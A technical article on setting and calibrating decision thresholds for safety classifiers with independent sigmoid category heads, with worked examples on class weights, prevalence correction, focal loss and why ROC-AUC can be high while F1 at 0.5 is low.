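# Choosing and calibrating thresholds for safety classifiers with independent sigmoid outputs

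## How a guard with independent sigmoid heads reaches a decision

A guard is a classifier that checks for harmful content in the prompts people send to an AI system, the responses the system produces, or both. Most guards sort harm into categories such as hate, crime or self-harm, and one common design gives each category its own score between 0 and 1. The guard flags a text when any score reaches a cut-off called the threshold, which is very often 0.5.

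Other guards, such as Meta's Llama Guard family, are language models that write their verdict in words. Guards that output scores tend to be smaller and faster. In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) timed their own half-billion-parameter guard, DuoGuard, at 16.47 milliseconds per input, compared with 58.88 for the eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. With a guard that outputs scores, however, somebody has to choose the score at which it flags an input.

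### From text to verdict

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a note that threatens a neighbour and mocks the neighbour's religion. The chatbot's operator runs a guard with five categories.

First an encoder, a neural network that has already learned from a large body of text, turns the request into a vector, which is just a long list of numbers. Each category has a head, the part of the guard that reads this vector and outputs the category's score. In the simplest version the head multiplies every entry of the vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. The sum is the head's logit, $z$, and it can be any number, positive or negative. The sigmoid function then maps it to a score between 0 and 1:

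$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, large positive logits give scores near 1, and large negative logits give scores near 0. A head is calibrated if its scores match frequencies. For example, one in five of the texts it scores 0.2 is harmful. The logit of a calibrated head is the log of the odds that the category applies, so a logit of 1.4 means odds of about 4 to 1.

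Here are some invented logits for the threatening note. The last column belongs to an alternative design, softmax, which comes up below.

| Category | Logit | Sigmoid score | Softmax score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Crime | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Vulgarity | −2.2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Sexual content | −4.0 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Self-harm | −5.0 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the hate and crime heads flag the text and the other three do not. Because the sigmoid always rises with the logit, a threshold of 0.5 on the score is the same as a threshold of 0 on the logit.

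The last step combines the five yes-or-no results into one. Under the any-category rule, the guard flags a text if at least one head's score passes its threshold. When all heads share a threshold, this is the same as comparing the highest score, here 0.80, with that threshold. The crime flag doesn't change the verdict on this note, but it could still affect what the operator does next, for example whether to refuse the request or send it to a human reviewer.

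### Why the scores need not sum to 1

The sigmoid scores in the table add up to 1.64. Many classifiers use softmax instead, which forces the scores to add up to exactly 1 by dividing each category's exponentiated logit by the total over all $K$ categories:

$$\text{softmax}(z)_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

Softmax scores sum to 1, so a higher logit for one category lowers the scores of the others. The crime logit is 0.9 in both columns, but the softmax score for crime is only 0.37 because hate has a higher logit and gets most of the total. A threshold of 0.5 would now miss the crime. At most one category can score above 0.5 under softmax, however many kinds of harm a text contains.

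Softmax also cannot represent "none of these" unless the designer adds a class for safe texts. Its outputs depend only on the differences between logits, so a text with a logit of −6 in all five categories scores 0.2 in each, and so does a text with +6 in all five. With sigmoids, the first text scores close to 0 in every category and the second scores close to 1.

Softmax suits classes that exclude one another, such as the digit in a photograph of a house number, but harm categories overlap. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes training data collected for a Polish guard, in which 3,104 texts fall into at least one harm category and carry 3,401 category labels in total. It also reports a test on 520 toxic prompts with 601 labels. DuoGuard has a category for jailbreak prompts, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. That category describes a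 technique, while most of the others describe subjects, so a jailbreak that asks for weapon instructions belongs in two categories.

### The training loss

Each head learns from its own yes-or-no question, and the standard loss for such a question is binary cross-entropy. For a text with label $y_c$ (1 if category $c$ applies, 0 if not) and score $p_c$, the guard's loss is the sum over its heads:

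$$L = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} \left[\, y_c \log p_c + (1 - y_c)\log(1 - p_c) \,\right]$$

When a head's label is 0 or 1, only one of the two terms is nonzero. If the category applies, the head contributes $-\log p_c$, which is small when the score is near 1 and grows without limit as the score approaches 0. If the category does not apply, the head contributes $-\log(1-p_c)$, which is small when the score is near 0 and grows without limit as it approaches 1. For the threatening note, whose correct labels are hate and crime, the hate head contributes 0.22, the crime head 0.34 and the other three heads 0.13 together, totalling 0.69. Deng and colleagues train DuoGuard on this loss, summed over 12 categories and averaged over the training texts. A harmful text can have several labels equal to 1, and a safe text has only zeros.

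The derivative of the loss with respect to a head's logit is $p_c - y_c$, that head's own error, and the scores and labels of the other categories do not appear in it. The heads are independent in that no head's score is used to calculate another's, although they share an encoder that training adjusts for all of them at once. This independence applies only to the calculation, and the harms themselves often occur together.

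Labels can also be fractions between 0 and 1. Wróbel and colleagues had an average of seven or eight volunteers rate each text, and used the share who chose a category as the label for that category. If 66% of raters called a text hateful, the hate label is 0.66. Binary cross-entropy still works with these labels. For a given text, it is lowest when the score equals the label, so a well-trained head estimates the share of raters who would choose its category.

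That makes their evaluation slightly awkward, because it counts a text as truly belonging to a category when at least 60% of raters agree but flags it when the score passes 0.5. If 55% of raters chose hate for a text, a head that predicted the raters perfectly would output 0.55 and flag it, and the evaluation would record a false alarm. That error would come from the difference between the two cut-offs, not from the head. It is unclear how many texts fall in this gap.

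### Three guards that use the design

Bielik Guard is the simplest example. A Polish-language encoder feeds a single linear layer with five outputs, one each for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm, and each output goes through its own sigmoid. The smaller version has 124 million parameters and represents a text as 768 numbers; the larger has 443 million. Wróbel and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5, which they call standard, and let users change it.

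DuoGuard has twelve heads on top of Qwen 2.5, a multilingual language model of the kind that normally generates text. Here it takes the encoder's place, with a final layer that outputs twelve logits where the original would predict the next word. The DuoGuard model card applies a sigmoid to each logit, takes the highest of the twelve scores and calls the text unsafe if that score is above 0.5. (The card still cites the paper under its 2025 title, *DuoGuard: A Two-Player RL-Driven Framework for Multilingual LLM Guardrails*. It is the same work as the 2026 minimax paper.)

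LionGuard 2 departs further from the template. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) built it for the Singapore government, using a ready-made OpenAI embedding model as the encoder. They leave that model unchanged and train only a small network of 0.85 million parameters on its output. For four of the six harm categories (hate, sexual content, self-harm and a catch-all for other misconduct), the network outputs one probability that the text reaches at least severity level 1 and another that it reaches level 2. For insults and physical violence, it outputs a single score each.

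Any text at level 2 is also at level 1, so the level-2 score should never be higher than the level-1 score. The network does not guarantee this, so when the level-2 score is higher, the published code, *lionguard2.py*, replaces both scores with their average. It does this before applying any threshold, which can change the decision. For example, raw scores of 0.3 for level 1 and 0.6 for level 2 both become 0.45, so a threshold of 0.5 no longer flags the text at level 2.

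LionGuard 2 also has a seventh head that scores only whether a text is safe or unsafe. Tan and colleagues take the overall verdict from this head instead of the any-category rule because they found that it improved F1, a summary of accuracy defined below. The verdict and the category scores can therefore contradict each other. Across 43,075 benchmark texts, the safe/unsafe head flagged 4.19% that no category head flagged, and passed 0.70% that at least one category head flagged. An operator who reads only the safe/unsafe head would let through that 0.70%, about 300 texts. Tan and colleagues describe the mismatch as conservative and write that no harmful text escapes, but these figures show only that the extra flags outnumber the missing ones.

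LionGuard 2 has no default threshold. Tan and colleagues report their results at 0.5, but the code returns scores and leaves the user to choose a threshold. So does the sample code on GovTech Singapore's *LionGuard* page, which also covers two newer variants with different embedding models. For the other two guards, 0.5 is the documented default. Mozilla.ai's software library wraps many guards in a common interface, and its pages on *DuoGuard* and *Bielik Guard* both set the threshold to 0.5 and apply the any-category rule. Both wrappers flag only scores strictly above the threshold, while other software may also flag scores equal to it, but this matters only when a score exactly equals the threshold. The choice of 0.5 matters far more, because it is a poor default for rare harms.

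### Counting the errors

Once a guard has a threshold, every text falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is harmful and whether the guard flags it. The table of these counts is the confusion matrix. An invented one for 1,000 texts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of texts that are harmful, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful texts that the guard flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Some papers report specificity, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate. Recall and the false-positive rate make up the guard's operating point, and moving the threshold changes both.

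Precision looks at the flags instead. Of the 125 flagged texts 80 are harmful, so precision is 64%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.64 \times 0.80}{0.64 + 0.80} \approx 0.71$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A guard therefore cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything or almost nothing.

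A guard with several heads has a confusion matrix for each head and another for the overall verdict, and the same text can count as an error in one and as correct in another. If a text is hateful but not criminal and only the crime head flags it, the result is a false negative for the hate head and a false positive for the crime head, but a true positive for the any-category verdict. Papers that report one F1 for all heads either pool the counts (micro F1) or compute F1 for each head and take the average (macro F1).

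A published false-positive rate can have the wrong denominator. Wróbel and colleagues ran the smaller Bielik Guard on 3,000 real user prompts and report that it flagged 2.83% of them, with a precision of 77.65% and a false-positive rate of 0.63%. Those percentages correspond to 85 flagged prompts, 66 of them harmful and 19 harmless. The 0.63% is 19 divided by all 3,000 prompts, but a false-positive rate should divide by the harmless ones alone. The exact number of harmless prompts is unknown because human annotators reviewed only those that at least one of the compared guards had flagged, which is also why the paper reports no recall. At most 2,934 of the prompts were harmless, so the true rate is 0.65% or a little above, and the error barely matters here. If half the prompts had been harmful, dividing by all of them would have halved the rate.

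All of these measures except prevalence depend on the threshold, but ROC-AUC does not. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold is lowered from the top of the scale to the bottom, and ROC-AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. A head that ranks every harmful text above every harmless one has a ROC-AUC of 1, and a head that scores at random has 0.5. Calculating ROC-AUC requires the scores themselves, so the confusion matrix above is not enough.

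### A running example

Real score distributions are messy, so this example uses an invented head whose behaviour is known exactly. Suppose that before producing a score, the head measures a single signal of how strongly a text resembles the harm in question. The signal follows a normal distribution with mean 0 among harmless texts and another with mean 2 among harmful texts, both with standard deviation 1.

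When both groups are plotted on one axis and scaled to the same total area, they form two bell curves of identical shape. The harmless curve peaks at 0, the harmful curve peaks at 2, and they cross at 1. Nearly all the area belongs to the harmless curve well to the left of 1 and to the harmful curve well to the right. In between, the curves overlap, so no threshold can separate the two groups cleanly.

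The ROC-AUC follows from the two means and the shared standard deviation. Draw one harmful and one harmless text at random and subtract the harmless signal from the harmful one. The difference is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, and the harmful text ranks higher whenever the difference is positive:

$$\text{ROC-AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.92$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. So the head ranks a random pair correctly 92% of the time. The signal is not yet a logit or a score, but any conversion that always rises with the signal keeps the texts in the same order, and the ROC-AUC stays at 0.92.

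## What a 0.5 threshold assumes, and why rare categories break it

If a head's scores are calibrated, a threshold of 0.5 flags a text exactly when it is more likely harmful than harmless. This is the right rule only if a false alarm is as bad as a miss. The usual ways of training on rare categories leave the scores uncalibrated, and a score of 0.5 can then correspond to almost any probability of harm.

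### What the two errors cost

Suppose a calibrated head gives a text the score $p$, so the text is harmful with probability $p$. Let a false alarm cost $c_{FP}$, a miss $c_{FN}$ and a correct decision nothing. Flagging the text is a mistake only if it is harmless, so flagging costs $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ on average. Passing it costs $p\,c_{FN}$ on average. Flagging is at least as cheap when

$$(1-p)\,c_{FP} \le p\,c_{FN}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p \ge \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

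*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out this cost rule in a more general form. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 1/20, or 0.05, and the guard should flag even some texts that are very probably harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

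The costs must be measured from the same baseline. In Elkan's general version, $c_{FP}$ is the cost of flagging a harmless text minus the cost of passing it, and $c_{FN}$ is the cost of passing a harmful text minus the cost of flagging it. Suppose every flag sends the text to a human reviewer, who costs $r$ and always judges correctly, and every harmful text that passes costs $H$. A correct flag then also costs $r$, so $c_{FN}$ is $H - r$ and the threshold is $r/H$. For this operator, 0.5 is right only if a missed harm costs exactly as much as two reviews. That seems far too low a cost for a missed harm in most of the categories that guards cover.

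Prevalence does not appear in the cost rule, because a calibrated score already includes it.

### A calibrated head at 1% prevalence

In the running example, let $x$ be the signal that the head measures. At a given $x$, the harmful curve is $e^{2x-2}$ times as high as the harmless one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text is harmful are this ratio times the odds before anyone has read the text, which depend only on the prevalence $\pi$. Taking logs gives the logit of a calibrated head:

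$$z = 2x - 2 + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

At a prevalence of 50%, the last term is zero and the score reaches 0.5 at $x = 1$, where the two curves cross. At 1%, the last term is −4.60 and the score reaches 0.5 only at $x = 3.30$. Harmful texts have an average signal of 2, so most of them score well below 0.5.

On 100,000 texts, of which 1,000 are harmful, the calibrated head with a threshold of 0.5 catches 97 harmful texts and raises 48 false alarms, for a recall of 0.10, a precision of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.17. Recall is low because of the threshold, not because of a fault in the head. A threshold of 0.5 minimizes total errors, which means flagging almost nothing when harm is rare. Here the head makes 951 errors, compared with 1,000 for a guard that never flags anything.

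Milder imbalance has the same effect. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) used logistic regression to predict which ovarian tumours were malignant, in a dataset where 20% of the tumours were malignant. Their standard model was well calibrated, but at a threshold of 0.5 it detected 31% of the malignant tumours and correctly classified 96% of the benign ones.

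### Class weights

Developers often respond to a rare category by making its positive examples count more in training. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a setting for this called `pos_weight`. It multiplies the positive term of binary cross-entropy by a weight $w$:

$$L = -\left[\,w\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

Consider texts that are truly harmful with probability $q$. Their average loss is $-[\,w\,q\log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\,]$. Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives the score that minimises it:

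$$\frac{p}{1-p} = w\,\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A weight of $w$ on positive examples multiplies the predicted odds by $w$, so a score of 0.5 means a true probability of $1/(1+w)$. A common choice for $w$ is the number of negative examples per positive one. At 1% prevalence, $w$ is 99, so a score of 0.5 means a true probability of 1%.

Dividing the odds by $w$, or subtracting $\ln w$ from the logit, undoes the weight. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, tested this correction on a deep network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 112,120 images, fewer than 2% of them labelled as pneumonia, and trained with weights equivalent to $w$ = 1, 9 and 99. Only the unweighted scores matched the actual pneumonia rates, and the mismatch grew with the weight as the formula predicts. After the correction, all three sets of scores were close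 to calibrated. However, they averaged each image's score over 80 networks, which tends to reduce overconfidence, so a single guard's corrected scores may be less well calibrated.

### Changing the mix of training examples

Another common response is to rebalance the training data by discarding common examples (undersampling) or duplicating rare ones (oversampling). Keeping one in 99 harmless texts multiplies the odds that a training text is harmful by 99, just as the weight did. In the running example, a head trained on balanced data has the logit $2x - 2$ and reaches a score of 0.5 at $x = 1$. At that threshold, its recall is 0.84 and its false-positive rate is 0.16.

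The table compares this head with the calibrated one on the same 100,000 texts. The last column adds up the errors, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 19.

| Head and threshold | Harmful texts caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, 0.5 | 97 | 48 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 17,200 |
| Calibrated, 0.05 | 569 | 3,360 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 11,600 |
| Balanced training, 0.5 | 841 | 15,700 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 18,700 |
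| No guard | 0 | 0 | – | – | 19,000 |

Imbalance can therefore make 0.5 too high or too low. At that threshold, the calibrated head flags too few texts and the balanced head flags too many, and with the relative harms assumed here, neither is much better than having no guard. The balanced head at 0.5 flags exactly the texts that the calibrated head would flag at 0.01. That threshold is right if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so whoever balanced the data in effect chose that ratio, probably without meaning to.

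One can deliberately rebalance the training data to make 0.5 the right threshold. Elkan proved that this requires multiplying the number of negative examples by $c_{FP}/c_{FN}$. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, that means keeping one harmless example in 19, whatever the prevalence. But Elkan recommends against rebalancing, at least for the Bayesian classifiers and decision trees he examines, because the class mix has little effect on what they learn. Training on the data as they are and moving the threshold is simpler.

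The tumour study supports this advice. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also trained their models on data balanced by undersampling, by oversampling and by SMOTE, which creates synthetic rare cases by interpolating between real ones. ROC-AUC stayed at 0.79 to 0.80 throughout. At a threshold of 0.5, the balanced models correctly identified 69% to 75% of the malignant tumours and 74% to 78% of the benign ones. The original model did about as well at a threshold of 0.192, the prevalence of malignant tumours in the training data.

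The balanced models' probabilities were much too high. Raising the malignant share from 19.2% to 50% multiplies the odds by 4.2, which should raise the logits by $\ln 4.2 = 1.44$. The measured shifts ranged from 1.32 to 1.50. The models were regressions with three predictors, so these results don't rule out that reweighting or resampling helps a large encoder learn a rare category better. If it does, the scores still need correcting afterwards.

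### Correcting for a different prevalence

Even without deliberate rebalancing, a guard's training data rarely contain harm at the rate found in real traffic. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the standard correction. For a single head with prevalence $\pi$ in training and $\pi'$ in deployment, a score of $p$ becomes

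$$p' = \frac{\dfrac{\pi'}{\pi}\,p}{\dfrac{\pi'}{\pi}\,p + \dfrac{1-\pi'}{1-\pi}\,(1-p)}$$

On the logit scale, this just replaces the old log prior odds with the new ones:

$$z' = z + \ln\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Correcting for a drop in prevalence from 50% to 1% subtracts 4.60 from every logit, so a score of 0.5 becomes 0.01 and a score of 0.99 becomes 0.5. Because the correction keeps the texts in the same order, an operator can leave the scores alone and move the threshold instead.

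Each head needs its own $\pi$. If half the training texts are harmful and the harmful ones are spread evenly over five categories without overlap, only 10% of each head's training examples are positive. A training set balanced between safe and harmful texts is therefore still imbalanced for every category head.

The formula assumes that only the proportion of harmful texts changes between training and deployment, while the harmful texts themselves stay similar, as do the harmless ones. This is doubtful for guards, because developers often add harmless texts to the training data because they look harmful, and such texts are less common in ordinary traffic. A calibrator fitted to labelled traffic, which a later section covers, does not need this assumption.

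The correction also needs a value for $\pi'$, and Saerens and colleagues show how to estimate one from unlabelled texts:

1. Start with the training prevalence as the estimate.
2. Correct all the scores using the current estimate.
3. Take the average corrected score as the new estimate, and repeat from step 2 until it settles.

They tested the procedure on artificial data with a small neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When the true prevalence was 10%, the average estimate over ten runs was 14.7%. Correcting with the estimates raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% using the true prevalence. They did not test a prevalence below 10%, and for a category with a prevalence of 1%, an error of the same size would be nearly five times the prevalence itself.

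### Focal loss

Focal loss, another popular choice for imbalanced data, reduces the weight of examples the head already gets right. It multiplies the loss on a positive example by $(1-p)^\gamma$ and the loss on a negative example by $p^\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0$ it is ordinary cross-entropy.

Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that minimising focal loss leads to the right choice of most likely class but the wrong probabilities. For a single sigmoid head, a score of 0.5 still means a probability of 0.5. Scores on either side are too close to the middle. The true odds can be recovered from the score:

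$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p\,\varphi(1-p)}{(1-p)\,\varphi(p)}, \qquad \varphi(v) = (1-v)^\gamma - \gamma(1-v)^{\gamma-1}\,v\ln v$$

With $\gamma = 2$, a score of 0.8 means a probability of 0.98, and a score of 0.25 means a probability of 0.05. If the cost rule gives a threshold of 0.05, the operator should therefore set it at 0.25 on this head. Focal loss by itself doesn't shift a threshold of 0.5, but every other threshold from the cost rule is wrong until someone converts the scores to probabilities. In practice, deep networks are often overconfident, which can partly cancel this effect.

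### Missing labels that count as negatives

Training sets for guards often combine sources that label different categories, so many labels are missing. Suppose a category applies to a text with probability $q$, but only a random share $s$ of the texts it applies to carry the label. If the training code treats every missing label as a 0, the text has a positive label with probability $sq$, and the head learns that probability as its score.

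If half the positive labels are missing, no text can score above 0.5, however obvious the harm. If a fifth are missing, a text needs a true probability of harm of 0.625 to score 0.5, and recall in the running example falls from 0.10 to 0.06.

*I trained a Prompt Injection Classifier Using a 14M Parameter Discriminator*, a Hugging Face forum post by DeshwalX, presents a guard with four sigmoid heads, two for the prompt and two for the response. A reply in the thread points out that about 75% to 80% of the training rows have no response labels, and that the standard PyTorch loss has no way to mark a label as unknown. The training code is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the missing labels were set to zero. Setting them to zero may do limited damage if most of those rows are prompts with no response, because the response heads could learn to score low only when there is no response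 to judge.

The usual remedy is masking, which leaves a head out of the loss whenever its label is missing. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard with 14 scores that uses a variant of this. A safe training text counts as negative for all 14 categories. A harmful text counts as positive for its labelled categories and as negative for at most one unrelated category, and the loss ignores the rest. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues argue that training would otherwise penalise categories that often occur together, such as fraud and illegal activities, and give rare categories far too many negatives. Masking removes the false zeros but also changes the share of positives that each head sees, so the prevalence correction still applies.

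### A guard benchmark where 0.5 was too high

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) varied the threshold for three models in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a benchmark of 21,640 prompts and responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. For two fine-tuned guards, Google's ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 peaked at around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. The threshold made little difference for the third, the general-purpose model Gemma 3 27B with instructions to act as a guard, which tended to flag too much.

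A peak near 0.1 suggests that the two guards score harmful texts too low. Rarity in the test data is not an obvious explanation, because two of the benchmark's three subsets have roughly equal numbers of safe and harmful texts. With calibrated scores and balanced data, the F1-optimal threshold, which a later section derives, cannot be below 1/3. The third subset complicates this somewhat because it contains many texts labelled "sensitive". Tasawong and colleagues counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful.

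All three models generate their verdicts as text, so their scores come from the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", not from sigmoid heads. The result is good evidence that 0.5 can be a poor default for guards, but it is little help in estimating how far off 0.5 is for a guard like DuoGuard or Bielik Guard.

### The case for 0.5

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) defend the default threshold of 0.5. They present LLaDA-Guard, which estimates how well a text fits the label "unsafe" compared with "safe", and they score it and twelve other guards by F1 at that threshold. They argue that tuning the threshold properly requires knowing the ratio of harmful to harmless texts in deployment, which is often unknown. They add that guards learn from mixtures of datasets with many different ratios. LLaDA-Guard flags a text when "unsafe" fits better, which they say assumes that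 both classes are equally common.

This convention is reasonable for comparing guards, since it measures what users get if they leave the settings alone. But their results also show how far F1 at 0.5 can fall below F1 at a better threshold. Next to F1 they report AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, which covers all thresholds. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of real user prompts, Qwen3Guard 8B has an AUPRC of 0.898 and an F1 of 0.689 at 0.5. Together, these two numbers imply that a better threshold exists. If F1 never exceeded $F$ at any threshold, precision at recall $r$ could be at most $Fr/(2r-F)$ wherever that is below 1. With $F = 0.689$, the area could not exceed 0.841. An area of 0.898 requires a threshold at which F1 is at least 0.755.

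Here 0.5 is probably too low, since Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in a strict mode that also counts "controversial" texts as unsafe. In the same results, 0.5 is clearly too high for ShieldGemma 27B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a benchmark of model responses, where the model has an AUPRC of 0.82 but an F1 of only 0.28. About half of those responses are unsafe, because Lek and colleagues kept only prompts that had both a safe and an unsafe response. Flagging everything would have given an F1 of about 0.67. The 0.5 threshold fails even with these balanced classes because the scores are not calibrated.

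A stronger argument for 0.5 applies when the ratio really is unknown. Saerens and colleagues mention the min-max criterion, which chooses the rule that does best under the least favourable prevalence. In the running example with equal costs, the least favourable prevalence is 50%, and the min-max rule is the balanced head with a threshold of 0.5. It misclassifies 16% of texts at any prevalence, and no other threshold has a lower worst-case error rate.

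The guarantee means accepting many more errors when harm is rare. At 1% prevalence, the min-max rule makes about 15,900 errors per 100,000 texts, compared with 951 for the calibrated head. Operators usually know something about their traffic. If an operator knows only that at most 5% of texts are harmful, the least favourable prevalence is 5%. Correcting the balanced head's scores to that value before applying the 0.5 threshold reduces errors at 1% prevalence to about 1,350, so a rough upper bound on prevalence gives most of the benefit of knowing it exactly.

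Choosing thresholds on a small labelled sample can work better still. Ovalle and colleagues call 0.5 a starting point and tell users to choose thresholds on a sample of their own conversations. Their guard's results show why. At 0.5, it flags 11.6% of the safe requests in their benchmark, where 46% of requests are harmful. Together with its F1 of 88.8%, these figures imply a recall of about 91% and a precision of 87%. With the same recall and false-positive rate on traffic where 1% of requests are harmful, precision would be about 7%.

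## Why ROC-AUC can be high while F1 at the threshold is low

ROC-AUC depends only on how a head ranks texts. F1 also depends on the threshold and on how common harm is in the test data, so the same head can have an F1 of 0.84 on one test set and 0.10 on another while its ROC-AUC stays at 0.92. A low F1 may just mean that the threshold is in the wrong place, which is easy to fix. It may also mean that the head ranks too many harmless texts near the top, in which case no threshold will give a high F1.

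### What ROC-AUC leaves out

Changing the scores does not change ROC-AUC if the texts stay in the same order. The calibrated and balanced heads from the previous section behave very differently at a threshold of 0.5, but both have a ROC-AUC of 0.92. If every score were halved, no text could reach 0.5 and the guard would flag nothing, but ROC-AUC would still be 0.92.

Rounding can break this rule by creating ties. In bfloat16, a compact number format that many models use, every score above about 0.998 rounds to 1, so texts with logits of 7 and 12 get the same score. Storing the logits avoids this problem.

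Prevalence makes no difference to ROC-AUC either. The measure compares one random harmful text with one random harmless text, however many of each there are. Precision, by contrast, mixes the two groups. With prevalence $\pi$, recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

Suppose the running example's threshold stays where the two bell curves cross, which gives a recall of 0.84 and a false-positive rate of 0.16. Only the share of harmful texts in the test set changes:

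| Prevalence | ROC-AUC | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The top row is close to what real guards achieve on benchmarks. According to a reply in the forum thread about DeshwalX's four-head guard, its harmful-prompt head has a ROC-AUC of 0.932 and an F1 of 0.860 at a threshold of 0.5. An operator can't infer from either number what F1 would be on traffic where harm is rare.

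Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, ran simulations much like this example. They drew negative scores from a bell curve centred at 0 and positive scores from curves centred at 0.5, 1 or 1.5, and varied the ratio of positives to negatives from 1:1 to 1:99. Across 1,000 repetitions, the typical ROC-AUC of each simulated classifier was the same at every ratio, while F1 at a fixed threshold changed.

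Adding negatives leaves ROC-AUC unchanged only if they resemble the ones already there. When Richardson and colleagues added negatives that scored below every positive, ROC-AUC rose. In the running example, adding nine trivially harmless texts for each existing harmless text raises ROC-AUC from 0.92 to 0.99, although the head is no better at the hard cases. A benchmark full of easy negatives, such as recipe requests, can therefore make a guard look excellent.

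### Precision at the prevalence of real traffic

Some categories are much rarer than 1%. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2023), which describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier, reports self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful content involving threats in 0.017%. These figures date from 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

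OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent, 0.03% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures are of the same order of magnitude as those from 2022, but the categories and users differ, so the two sets don't show a trend.

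The table applies a hypothetical head with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate to a million texts at each prevalence.

| Content | Prevalence | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm (2022) | 0.04% | 360 | 9,996 | 3.5% |
| Threatening hate (2022) | 0.017% | 153 | 9,998 | 1.5% |
| Suicidal ideation or intent (2025) | 0.05% | 450 | 9,995 | 4.3% |
| Emotional attachment (2025) | 0.03% | 270 | 9,997 | 2.6% |
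| Psychosis or mania (2025) | 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

If the head's scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in the running example, reaching this operating point requires a ROC-AUC of about 0.995. Even then, at least 95% of the head's flags are false alarms in every row. For half the flags to be correct at 90% recall, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.036% for self-harm and 0.015% for threatening hate.

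Rarity also makes the prevalence estimates uncertain. If a classifier used for measurement wrongly flags 0.05% of ordinary messages, it produces as many false cases of suicidal ideation as real ones. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly. It also says it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall.

Accuracy doesn't show any of this, since a guard that flags nothing is 99.96% accurate on self-harm at the 2022 rate. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they audited their human annotators, because agreement between annotators and auditors could be arbitrarily high just from both passing the many harmless texts. For each category, they instead audited ten texts labelled as undesired and ten with a model score above 0.5, and calculated F1 on those.

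### A high ROC-AUC with almost no recall

Low prevalence lowers precision but doesn't affect recall. Recall can still be close to zero at a strict threshold when ROC-AUC is above 0.9. ROC-AUC is the average, over harmful texts, of the share of harmless texts that score lower. If every harmful text scores higher than exactly 94% of harmless ones, ROC-AUC is 0.94. Recall is then zero if the operator accepts a false-positive rate of at most 5%, but rises to 100% if the limit is 6%.

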